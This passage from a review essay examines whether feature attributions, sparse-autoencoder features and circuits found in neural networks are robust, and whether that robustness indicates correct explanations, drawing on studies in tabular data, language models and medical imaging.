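L_task penalises wrong predictions, s is Spearman's correlation between the features' ranks by absolute attribution, and p is Pearson's correlation between the raw attributions. The weight λ sets the importance of agreement, and μ divides that weight between the two correlations. The minus sign before λ follows the paper's description, because the plus sign in the published formula would reward disagreement.

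Pearson correlation can be almost 1 even when features swap ranks, as the first two do in the attributions (1, 2, 100) and (2, 1, 100). Rank correlation on absolute values ignores sign, so it equals 1 for the attributions (1, 2, 3) and (−1, −2, −3).

The researchers trained small networks on three tabular datasets, using the gradient and integrated gradients as E₁ and E₂. On California Housing, the share of feature pairs that these two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the loss did not include, rose from 56% to 79%. The table shows how much accuracy fell at λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.75.

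| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | Network trained for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% |

Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on all three datasets, including 1.2 points on Electricity. But with Pearson's correlation alone (μ = 0), accuracy on California Housing fell to 80.3%, below that of the linear model, which is much easier to explain.

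Training for agreement made the networks closer to linear. This makes sense because integrated gradients uses the average slope along a path, and in a linear model the slope is the same everywhere. But linearity does not fully explain the gain in agreement, since strong weight decay made networks similarly linear with almost no such gain.

To check that the explanations were still informative, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often at least one random feature appeared in the top five. With the training, this rate fell from 43.1% to 0.1% for SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing but rose from 8.7% to 20.4% for SHAP on California Housing. Most of the other results improved or changed little, so the training usually did not produce agreement by making explanations meaningless, but there was at least one clear exception.

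### What the improvement is worth as evidence

Retraining produces a different network, so a stable explanation from a bank's new model does not show why its old model rejected an applicant. On the Electricity dataset, the drop in accuracy alone means that the original and retrained networks must label at least about 120 of the 9,619 test records differently, and they may use different features even where their labels match.

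Agreement also loses value as evidence once it has been a training target. In the earlier example of two independent methods that each flag 80% of used features and 30% of unused ones, the methods agree on 63% of features if the network uses half of them. Training could raise this to about 82% in either of these ways:

| Effect of training | Agreement | Probability that the network uses a feature both methods flag |
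|---|---|---|
| Both methods become more accurate (90% and 10%) and stay independent | 82% | 0.99 |
| Accuracy stays the same, but one method matches the other half the time regardless of the truth | 82% | 0.79 |

The agreement rate cannot distinguish these cases. Other evidence can, such as the test with random features.

The main reply is that a smoother model may really be easier to explain, in which case training removes the cause of the instability instead of hiding it. Tan and Tian proved that a robust model gives robust explanations "for free", without smoothing them afterwards. In 2025 experiments, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that networks trained with a smoothed ReLU had simpler plain gradients, which reduced the need to explain a smoothed substitute.

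The most direct evidence comes from Yeh and colleagues, who compared an ordinary digit classifier with one trained to resist adversarial examples. Every explanation method they tested had lower sensitivity and lower infidelity on the robust network. Stability and faithfulness can therefore improve together, although part of the drop in infidelity may reflect only a change in scale. Infidelity is a squared error, so halving every output and attribution divides it by four without making the explanation any better.

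This reply helps a developer who can still choose which model to deploy. A hospital could reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate network if its explanations are more faithful. But this reply does not help an auditor who has to explain decisions an existing network has already made.

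## The criteria applied to features and circuits inside networks

Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by the input's features. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network, usually a language model, by its internal parts. Schuster and Boge mention this research and intend their criteria to cover it, but they don't apply them to it. Mechanistic interpretability is a good test of their claim that the criteria are general, because researchers can change any internal part of a network and see the effect on the output.

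### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers for each token. Attention heads add information from other tokens to this list, and small networks called MLPs process it further. One can draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLPs, with an edge wherever one part takes another's output as input. A circuit is a subset of this graph that supposedly carries out one task. In a common test task, indirect object identification (IOI), the input is "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and the correct prediction is "Mary".

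Researchers find circuits by activation patching. They run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, for example with different names. They then insert one part's output from the corrupted run into the clean run and measure how far the prediction moves. A method called ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes those with little effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, a software library with thirteen circuit-finding methods, give its score for the edge from part u to part v as

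(xᵤ − x′ᵤ) · ∂L/∂xᵥ,

where xᵤ and x′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, xᵥ is v's input and L measures performance on the task. This has the same form as gradient times input, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient along a path, as integrated gradients does.

Circuits show how parts work together. Researchers also want to know what the activations at one place in the network represent, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations h as a much longer list z with few non-zero entries, and then rebuilds h from it:

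z = σ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest (the TopK version). Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², and some versions add a penalty for using many entries. Each entry of z is a feature, and its column in W₂ is the feature's direction in the space of activations. A person or another language model reads passages that activate the feature and then labels it.

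The criteria need two adjustments for features and circuits. First, Schuster and Boge's cases are single predictions or whole models, but a circuit explains one behaviour over many prompts, so its case is a network together with a task. Second, EMR has no φ, but comparing two autoencoders requires one, because the fifth feature of one has no connection with the fifth feature of the other.

| What is compared | Criterion | d | φ |
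|---|---|---|---|
| Two autoencoders trained from different random seeds | EMR-1 | Share of features without a close match | Pairs up the features |
| One autoencoder on original and edited text | EMR-1 | 1 minus the overlap of active features | Not needed |
| One circuit-finding method on different samples of prompts | EMR-1 | 1 minus the overlap of edges | Not needed |
| Two circuit-finding methods on one task | ER-1 | 1 minus the overlap of edges | Not needed if both use the same graph |
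| Two algorithms read from one network | ER-1 | Whether the steps and their locations match | Pairs up the steps |

Overlap here is the Jaccard index, as in the earlier comparison of word lists.

### Autoencoders trained from different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features of one autoencoder with those of the other twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, each time making the paired directions as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Cosine similarity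 is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Autoencoders trained on the same Pythia layer with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, using autoencoders with about 131,000 features. With nine seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others. The autoencoders clearly fail EMR-1, because the network and data are identical within each comparison.

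Some of the unshared features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well which passages would activate it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Individual features may also be the wrong unit to compare. Suppose one autoencoder finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest cosine similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, so no feature counts as shared, yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. If d compared the spaces instead of the features, it would be zero.

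Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but the space they spanned in one run closely matched the space they spanned in others. In a synthetic dataset with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a plane, the first group reappeared almost every time and the second about a quarter of the time. For the second group, the autoencoders recovered the plane but not the individual features. This shows that confining features to a plane can make them unstable, but not that such confinement causes all the instability in real models.

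The unstable features also had less effect on GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstructed activations and fed the result back into the network. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, but removing the stable ones still harmed the predictions far more.

Choosing an autoencoder by stability alone would favour one that reconstructs activations less accurately. An older type that penalises the sum of the entries had almost no unstable features (0.3%), but it explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK at about the same sparsity.

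### Whether the labels are robust

A good label is weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, some features still received labels that predicted their activity well. Stability across seeds did distinguish the random network from the trained one, because the random network had far fewer stable features.

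*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the features that are active before and after edits to a prompt. Adding context or wrapping the prompt in extra text changed the set of active features more than local edits such as punctuation noise did. This isn't necessarily a failure of EMR-1, since extra context gives the network more to represent. The comparison tests the features, not their labels. To test a label, one could make the same edits to the passages used to score it and check whether it still predicts where the feature is active.

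### Several circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 536 ways to read the units as logic gates consistent with their activations.

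One circuit can have several interpretations. For example, a unit that adds two binary inputs, a and b, has an activation of 0, 1, 1 or 2 for the four possible input pairs. It is an OR gate if activations above 0.5 count as true, and an AND gate if only those above 1.5 do.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching the network for its steps. To test a match, they took the value a step takes on a different input, inserted it into both the algorithm and the network, and checked that the outputs still agreed. They tried two algorithms for XOR, and both matched perfectly, at a total of 159 places or combinations of places in the network.

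Explanatory pluralism does not easily justify this result, because all the explanations had the same goal and level of detail. XOR can be correctly defined as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", but these definitions describe different computations. When both inputs are true, the two intermediate steps are both true in the first computation and both false in the second. Logic gates may also be the wrong unit of explanation. If the network computes (a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1), that formula describes it exactly, and neither set of gates does.

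Larger networks were more ambiguous. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two units to five. The number fell when the network had to compute several functions at once, so a network with many tasks might be less ambiguous than expected for its size.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar problem in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit for IOI, then for a second one with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. With all edges outside the circuit set to zero, each circuit still ranked the right name above the wrong one on all the test prompts.

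Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has no unique mechanism for the task and no common core of indispensable edges. Their evidence for the first claim is stronger. In 20 searches without the penalty, only 20 edges appeared every time, or 0.3% of all the edges found, but this percentage can only fall as more searches are added. If each search had picked 3% of the edges at random, almost certainly no edge would have appeared in all 20 searches. A set of 11 recurring edges also scored over 90% by itself. When the researchers banned the three most important of these, the search found no accurate circuit for the whole task, though it succeeded after they split the prompts by the order of the names.

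Circuits found for the same task differ partly because the criterion they must meet is weak. With another search method, the lowest overlap between two circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) was 0.06 when they only had to produce the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

### Circuits from new data and new settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B for IOI, subject-verb agreement, and naming a year later than a given one. In one test, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement and searched for a circuit with each.

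| Change to the data | Average overlap of circuits | Outputs that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8. The averages here are well below that. The paraphrasing figure excludes verb agreement, so it isn't fully comparable with the others.

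Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the year task, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the instruction-tuned Llama, with an overlap of 0.086, or three shared edges. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. On IOI, two other versions had an overlap of 0.071, or one shared edge. These circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they were poor explanations regardless of their overlap.

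Some of the variation is real, because an edge's effect still varied between prompts when the researchers patched edges of GPT-2 small exactly instead of estimating the effects. The standard deviation was about half the average effect. Under EAP it often exceeded the average, so the approximation adds error. More prompts or better estimates could reduce some of this instability, and the researchers accept that the instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally correct.

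### Different edges, same function

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* how much depends on d. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence (after "A B C D … A B C", the answer is D), with words of different frequencies. In the largest model, circuits from separate samples of equally common words overlapped by only 0.39 on average. But a circuit from one sample worked just as well on another, with 99% to 102% of the original accuracy across the five models. The circuits therefore fail EMR-1 if d counts edges but pass if it compares performance. A single edge seems to be the wrong unit here, because the network has several routes for the same information and the search keeps whichever one happens to test well.

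If d is based on performance, it could hide real differences, as with the earlier horse and watermark networks. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these networks, removing parts confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the circuits then differed in both edges and function. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) also reports discrimination in transformers that find formulas for data. Circuits for the same operation shared most of their parts, and different operations had distinct circuits.

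Agreement between methods was also low. The overlap between ACDC and EAP-IG circuits of equal size fell from 0.60 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.28 in the largest. This failure of ER-1 partly reflects error in EAP-IG. In the largest model, the EAP-IG circuits answered 2% of prompts correctly, compared with 88% for the ACDC circuits, and EAP-IG needed five times as many edges to reach 60%.

### Intervention as a check

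Unlike an attribution, a circuit is a part of the network that researchers can isolate, so one response to this instability is to test the circuit directly instead of relying on agreement. If the circuit carries out the task, the network should still perform the task when everything else is disabled and fail when the circuit is disabled. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits did well on both tests. Each outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and disabling the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the rest.

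Interventions can also have similar effects when the learned features differ. *SALVE* (2025) trained ten autoencoders that learned different features of the same classifier. Suppressing the main feature for each class gave consistent results about which classes were easy to disrupt, whichever autoencoder the feature came from.

These tests can rule out a bad circuit, but they can't distinguish between circuits that all pass, such as the 85 for XOR. Their results also depend on whether a disabled part's activation is replaced with zero, an average or an activation from another prompt, so the problem of choosing a baseline arises again. Seth and colleagues note that changing the replacement can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. In the Pythia experiments, edges found with words of a given frequency helped slightly more on those words when the replacements came from corrupted prompts,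 but this advantage was not significant with zeros or averages.

A test can also overstate how well a circuit works. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any part in the circuit, including those the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points.

Disabling parts one at a time can miss a mechanism with backups. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of their three core IOI edges from the full GPT-2, accuracy stayed above 99%. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing between the two names.

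Finally, an intervention may create the effect it appears to reveal. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that patching can activate a normally dormant pathway, so that a successful test misrepresents how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still predicts and controls the model's behaviour. That is enough for an engineer who wants to steer the model, but an auditor may need to know how the model reached a past decision when no one intervened.

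## Robust explanations checked against known answers

In a known-answer test, researchers build the data or the model so that they know the correct explanation in advance. Such tests could show how strongly passing ER and EMR correlates with being correct, a question Schuster and Boge leave to future work. This requires measuring robustness and correctness on the same explanations, which few studies do.

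"Correct" can also mean two things. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. In the earlier watermark example, the horse is correct in the first sense and the watermark in the second.

### How researchers make a known answer

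The simplest way is to plant features in random data. Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025), in *WISCA*, generated tables of random numbers and computed each target from three or four columns, leaving the other columns as noise. In one table of 30 columns, the label depends on the range in which X falls, where

X = 13·F27 − F22 + F16² − 1.5·F12.

A good explanation is supposed to rank these four features first, but a model may ignore some of them. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the paper describes, F27 can change X by 13 and F22 by only 1. A model that used F27 alone would then classify more than 90% of the records correctly. An explanation that gave F22 no credit would describe that model correctly but still fail the test.

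Planting an object in an image also doesn't guarantee that the network uses all of it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) argues that a photograph of a bird can't supply a known answer, because a network may classify it partly by the background. It instead places circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. If the shapes and backgrounds are unrelated, the network has to use the shape. But it could still recognise a triangle by one corner, in which case a correct saliency map would leave most of the triangle blank.

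A better way to find out what the network uses is to remove something and run the network again. The FunnyBirds dataset consists of computer-drawn birds, and each class has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The importance of part j is

g(j) = f(x) − f(x without part j).

The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures are not unusual inputs. If the network ignores the beak, the beak's importance is zero, whatever the designers intended. But this method is occlusion with an ideal replacement, so it measures a part's contribution as occlusion does, by how much the output changes when the part is removed. If either the beak or the wings alone would be enough for the network, removing just one changes nothing, so both get zero importance.

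Another option is to test an explanation method on a transparent model, such as a short list of rules that anyone can read. The model's behavior is then known, but a method that succeeds on a short list of rules may still fail on a trained network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues add that hand-written rules can only test methods that need only the model's inputs and outputs.

A simulation of a physical process can supply the true effect of each input on the outcome, and a radiologist can outline a lesion. Both give answers about the world, but neither shows what a network has learned. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a review of explanation methods for three-dimensional scans, lists choosing a correct answer as an open problem for this field.

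### Similar scores, wrong answers

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the FunnyBirds images into black-and-white silhouettes and compared six explanation methods with the measured effect of removing each bird part. Similarity adds up the smaller of the two maps' values at each pixel, so identical maps score 1. AUC measures how well a map separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, and a random map scores 0.5.

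| Method | Similarity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

The first three methods have almost the same similarity score, far from 1, and an AUC close to chance. LIME and KernelSHAP have a high AUC because they separate the bird from the background, but they fail to pick out the right parts of the bird. Methods with equal average scores can still produce different maps for the same image. The averages also describe few individual images. For integrated gradients, the standard deviation is 0.43, which is only possible if most images score near 0 or near 1.

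On a table with three features, the gradient scored 0.98 for similarity to the known answer. Integrated gradients scored 0.64, DeepLIFT 0.64, KernelSHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56. A majority vote would have favoured the four lower-scoring methods. However, much of the gap comes from how the test defines the known answer, as the change in output when one feature falls by a hundredth of its range. That is almost the definition of the gradient, while the other four methods compare the input with zero.

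Suppose the model is 0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂ and the input is (0.2, 0.8). Lowering x₁ by 0.01 reduces the output by 0.005, and lowering x₂ by the same amount reduces it by 0.0025, so x₁ gets two thirds of the credit in the known answer. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (0.1, 0.2), so x₁ gets one third. The similarity between the two results is 0.67, although both calculations are exact. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the four methods are wrong, and better evidence that they measure something different from the known answer.

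In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) planted known features in images for one linear and three non-linear classification tasks. Popular explanation methods often did no better than random maps or edge detectors. The methods also marked features as important that had no statistical relationship to the label, including suppressor variables. As in the earlier suppressor example, this is a reason not to use the maps to learn about the data, but it doesn't by itself show that the maps are wrong about the networks.

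### A known answer in real brain scans

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, created a known answer without altering the images. They trained convolutional networks on brain scans from about 45,000 people to predict measurements of a single region, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. Such measurements vary with head size and age, so a network could estimate one region from the rest of the brain. They therefore subtracted the part of each measurement that other regions could predict. When they then removed the target region from the scans, the networks' R² (the share of variation predicted) fell to about zero.

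SmoothGrad consistently concentrated its attributions in the correct region. Grad-CAM often missed the region, and LRP marked large areas outside it. These extra areas appeared under several versions of LRP's rules and remained visible when the researchers averaged the maps over many people. LRP is therefore the strongest candidate in these studies for explanations that are wrong despite being consistent and shared by several variants. However, LRP's simplest rule, equivalent to gradient times input, did well.

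The check shows that the region is necessary, but it is weaker evidence that everything else is irrelevant. Suppose a region's measured volume is v = l + g, where l is specific to the region and g comes from head size. The networks had to predict l. A network could do this by estimating v from the region and g from the rest of the brain, then subtracting g from v. Removing the region would leave only g, which carries no information about l, so R² would fall to zero even though the network uses the rest of the brain. Head size would then be a suppressor, and some attributions outside the region would be faithful.

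The same study shows that agreement between two methods can be misleading. For a network that predicts a person's age, LRP and Excitation Backprop indicated that the brain's fluid-filled ventricles mattered more for people with multiple sclerosis than for healthy people. SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT indicated that they mattered less. A researcher who ran only one of these pairs would have seen agreement. The correct explanation isn't known for this task, so the conflict doesn't show which pair was right.

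A method's accuracy also depends on the type of image. On ImageNet photographs, LRP and Grad-CAM scored well and SmoothGrad did comparatively poorly. Siegel and colleagues conclude that LRP's usual rules and Grad-CAM suit photographs, with their sharp edges and distinct objects, better than brain scans. Part of the reversal may come from how accuracy was scored. The score for photographs presumably counts attributions inside the object, but a network may use the surroundings. SmoothGrad was the most stable method in Repetto and colleagues' worst-case test on skin images, but Siegel and colleagues' results show that this stability doesn't guarantee accuracy on a new kind of image.

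### When agreement goes with correctness

Banegas-Luna and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that agreement can help. They trained six kinds of model on six synthetic datasets and applied six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. They then combined the attributions in several ways and scored each result by how high it ranked the planted features. If N features are planted, the score is

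Σ h(i)/i ÷ Σ 1/i, for i from 1 to N,

where h(i) is 1 if the feature in position i is a planted one and 0 otherwise. With four planted features, a noise feature in fourth place lowers the score to 0.88, and one in first place lowers it to 0.52.

WISCA, the paper's own rule for combining attributions, rescales them and gives less weight to uncertain predictions. The individual methods that ranked features most like this consensus almost always identified the planted features best, so agreement with the consensus was a useful sign of correctness here. The consensus generally matched the best individual method, which is valuable because nobody knows in advance which method will be best on real data.

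The result depended on the method used to combine the attributions. Simple voting identified every planted feature on three datasets but did worse on the other three, where one of the models had trained badly. The geometric mean failed because a single attribution of zero makes the whole product zero.

These datasets are also unusually well suited to a consensus because their noise columns are random and unrelated to the planted ones, so nothing misleads all the methods at once. One of the two methods closest to the consensus measures how much each feature improves the splits in a random forest. When the model being explained is a neural network, this measure describes a forest trained on similar data, not the network. It can identify the planted features even if the network ignores them, so its success is stronger evidence that the explanation matches the data than that it matches the model.

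Tests with known answers are harder when features are correlated. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five methods on XAI-Bench, a set of tests with known explanations, and found that correlation between features affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. If so, methods will tend to get worse together, and running a second one offers little protection against errors. A method called MAPLE did better than Shapley-based methods when correlation was high. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026) describes a possible shared error in detecting poultry disease from sound recordings. Several models and methods may give high attributions to a constant background noise, which then looks like a robust explanation although it has nothing to do with disease.

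### A simulated furnace

In *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling* (2024), Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues compared five explanation methods using a chemical simulation of an electric arc furnace, which melts metal to make steel. The inputs include the arc's power and the oxygen rate, and the target is the share of carbon in the steel. The simulation can calculate the derivative of the target with respect to each input, so the researchers knew every input's true effect. They generated about 10,000 examples and added increasing noise to the training data. They repeated the test with a simple function of two inputs.

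One study trained a linear regression, a group of small neural networks and LightGBM, which combines decision trees. As noise made the models less accurate, explanations based on slopes generally moved further from the true effects. With LightGBM on the furnace data, a little noise initially improved these explanations, perhaps because it smoothed the model. Averaging slopes over nearby examples worked better than using a single gradient. LIME and SHAP did poorly even without noise.

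The linear regression shows that an explanation can be perfectly stable and faithful to the model but wrong about the process. Its gradient describes the model exactly and is the same for every input, but these explanations still scored badly on the simple curved function because the model itself was wrong.

The low scores of LIME and SHAP call for more caution. Kantz and colleagues multiply each attribution by its feature's value, rescale the results to the range 0 to 1, and subtract the average squared error from 1. They acknowledge that the score favours methods that report slopes. For the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ at (−2, 1, 0), with a baseline of zero, exact SHAP values score as follows.

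| Step | True slopes | Exact SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Before scaling | (1, 1, 1) | (−2, 1, 0) |
| Multiplied by the input | (−2, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 0) |
| Rescaled from 0 to 1 | (0, 1, 0.67) | (1, 0.25, 0) |

The score is 0.33. SHAP values already include the size of the input, so the score multiplies by it twice.

The baseline for guessing has a similar problem, because it depends on the number of features. Kantz and colleagues found that uninformative explanations scored about 0.55 on the function with two inputs. With two features, the rescaling leaves only their order, so guessing scores about 0.5. With ten features, two unrelated lists of evenly distributed random numbers would score about 0.77 on average. A score of 0.7 on the furnace data could therefore be worse than guessing.

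### Stability and clinical evidence

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (*Medical Image Analysis*, 2026) makes the broadest claim for robustness. The researchers applied eight explanation methods to several network architectures, using brain scans from two large collections and two prediction tasks. They then calculated seven measures of explanation quality and compared them with three kinds of clinical evidence: local differences in brain tissue, associations with the volumes of brain regions, and radiologists' judgement.

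Many conventional measures correlated negligibly with this evidence, and several depended heavily on the network's architecture. Only the robustness score did well throughout. It measures how stable a method's explanations are when the network is retrained from different random starting weights. The researchers propose this score as a proxy for clinical relevance because it is much cheaper to obtain than a radiologist's assessment.

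This supports a link between stability and agreement with medical knowledge, but it doesn't show that stable explanations describe the networks better. An explanation's stability can conflict with its accuracy about the model. Suppose two measurements, x₁ and x₂, are always equal and both reflect a disease. One training run produces the model f = x₁ and another produces f = x₂. Their gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are correct for each model but completely unstable between runs. If the measurements average zero, the conditional Shapley values at (1, 1) are (0.5, 0.5) for both models. These values are stable and correctly suggest that both measurements are related to the disease, but they don't show which one either model uses.

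Such cases seem to be common in tabular data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a survey of 77 public datasets, with 20 tree-based models trained on each from different random seeds. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features swapped places in the SHAP ranking more than 10% of the time. Some of those swaps may accurately reflect differences between the models.

A method could also score well on stability and clinical relevance even if its maps depended little on the network. Some of the sharpest edges in a brain scan surround the ventricles, which enlarge with age and in Alzheimer's disease. A method that mostly marked edges would therefore produce similar maps after every retraining, and those maps would overlap with real signs of disease. Randomising the network's weights would help identify such a method, because its maps would change little.

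Smaller studies had similar results to the *Medical Image Analysis* study. In *A Quantitative Evaluation Protocol for Assessing the Clinical Usefulness*, Chakroborty and Liu (2026) examined networks that detect Alzheimer's disease and found that Grad-CAM++ was unstable and matched clinical evidence poorly. Backpropagation and guided backpropagation were more consistent and highlighted clinically important regions. In *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, NormGrad had the best hit rates on marked regions, 0.863 and 0.778 on two datasets. Its consistency scores differed by only 0.001 and 0.005 on average between retrained models, although a small difference between averages can hide larger changes in individual maps.

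The pattern also appears outside medicine. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) compares SHAP with VoTE-XAI, a method based on formal logic, on attacks against mobile networks. VoTE-XAI gave more similar explanations for attacks of the same type than SHAP did. It also identified features that SHAP missed and that match how the attacks are known to work.

Whether a method is stable depends on the disturbance. Chakroborty and Liu favour guided backpropagation, but *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of medical imaging, identifies it and LRP as the methods most vulnerable to noise. Their maps changed by more than 40% after minor alterations. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights, guided backpropagation's maps stayed almost unchanged, so its consistency is weak evidence of faithfulness.

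The regions that methods agree on can also match clinical evidence. In *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies*, six methods highlighted similar brain regions. For three of the five types of brain damage, these regions overlapped with grey matter differences that a conventional statistical analysis had found. That analysis found no significant differences for the other two types, so it could not be used to check those maps. The six methods included Grad-CAM and LRP, which Siegel and colleagues found unreliable on brain scans. Methods may agree on broad regions even when some are wrong about the exact location.

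### How much evidence there is

The table lists the main studies and whether each measures a match with the model or with the world.

| Study | Coverage | Correctness means | Relation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* | 8 methods, 2 tasks, several architectures | Match with clinical evidence | Stability across retraining goes with correctness |
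| Banegas-Luna and colleagues | 6 methods, 6 datasets, 6 kinds of model | Match with planted features | Closeness to the consensus goes with correctness |
| Kantz and colleagues | 5 methods, 2 processes, 3 kinds of model | Match with the simulated process | Correctness generally falls as noise makes the model less accurate |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | 9 methods, 3 types of data, 1 model for each | Match with the model's response to changes | Several methods score alike and low |
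| Siegel and colleagues | 8 families of methods, 4 kinds of task, mainly 1 architecture | Mostly match with a region the model needs | Variants of one method share the same apparent errors |

The two clearest positive relations in the table are between robustness and how well explanations match facts about the world. The studies that come closest to testing whether explanations match the model did not set out to measure stability, and they include the cases where similar methods fail together. Most of the networks are convolutional, and none of the five studies tests a language model.

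The *Medical Image Analysis* result is also based on only eight methods. With so few, the correlation between average stability and average correctness must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Adding architectures gives more data points, but they all come from the same eight methods.

Everyday research adds little evidence. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reviewed 75 studies and found that 62 did not evaluate robustness. Three of the others compared explanations from networks trained on different data, and all three concluded that the explanations were stable, one of them from a correlation of 0.59. Checks by people are also rare, and *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* found them in only 10 of the studies it reviewed, or 8%. In studies of lung nodules, Grad-CAM++ overlapped with radiologists' marks by 73% and Grad-CAM by 41%,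 but those figures don't show which map better describes what the network used.
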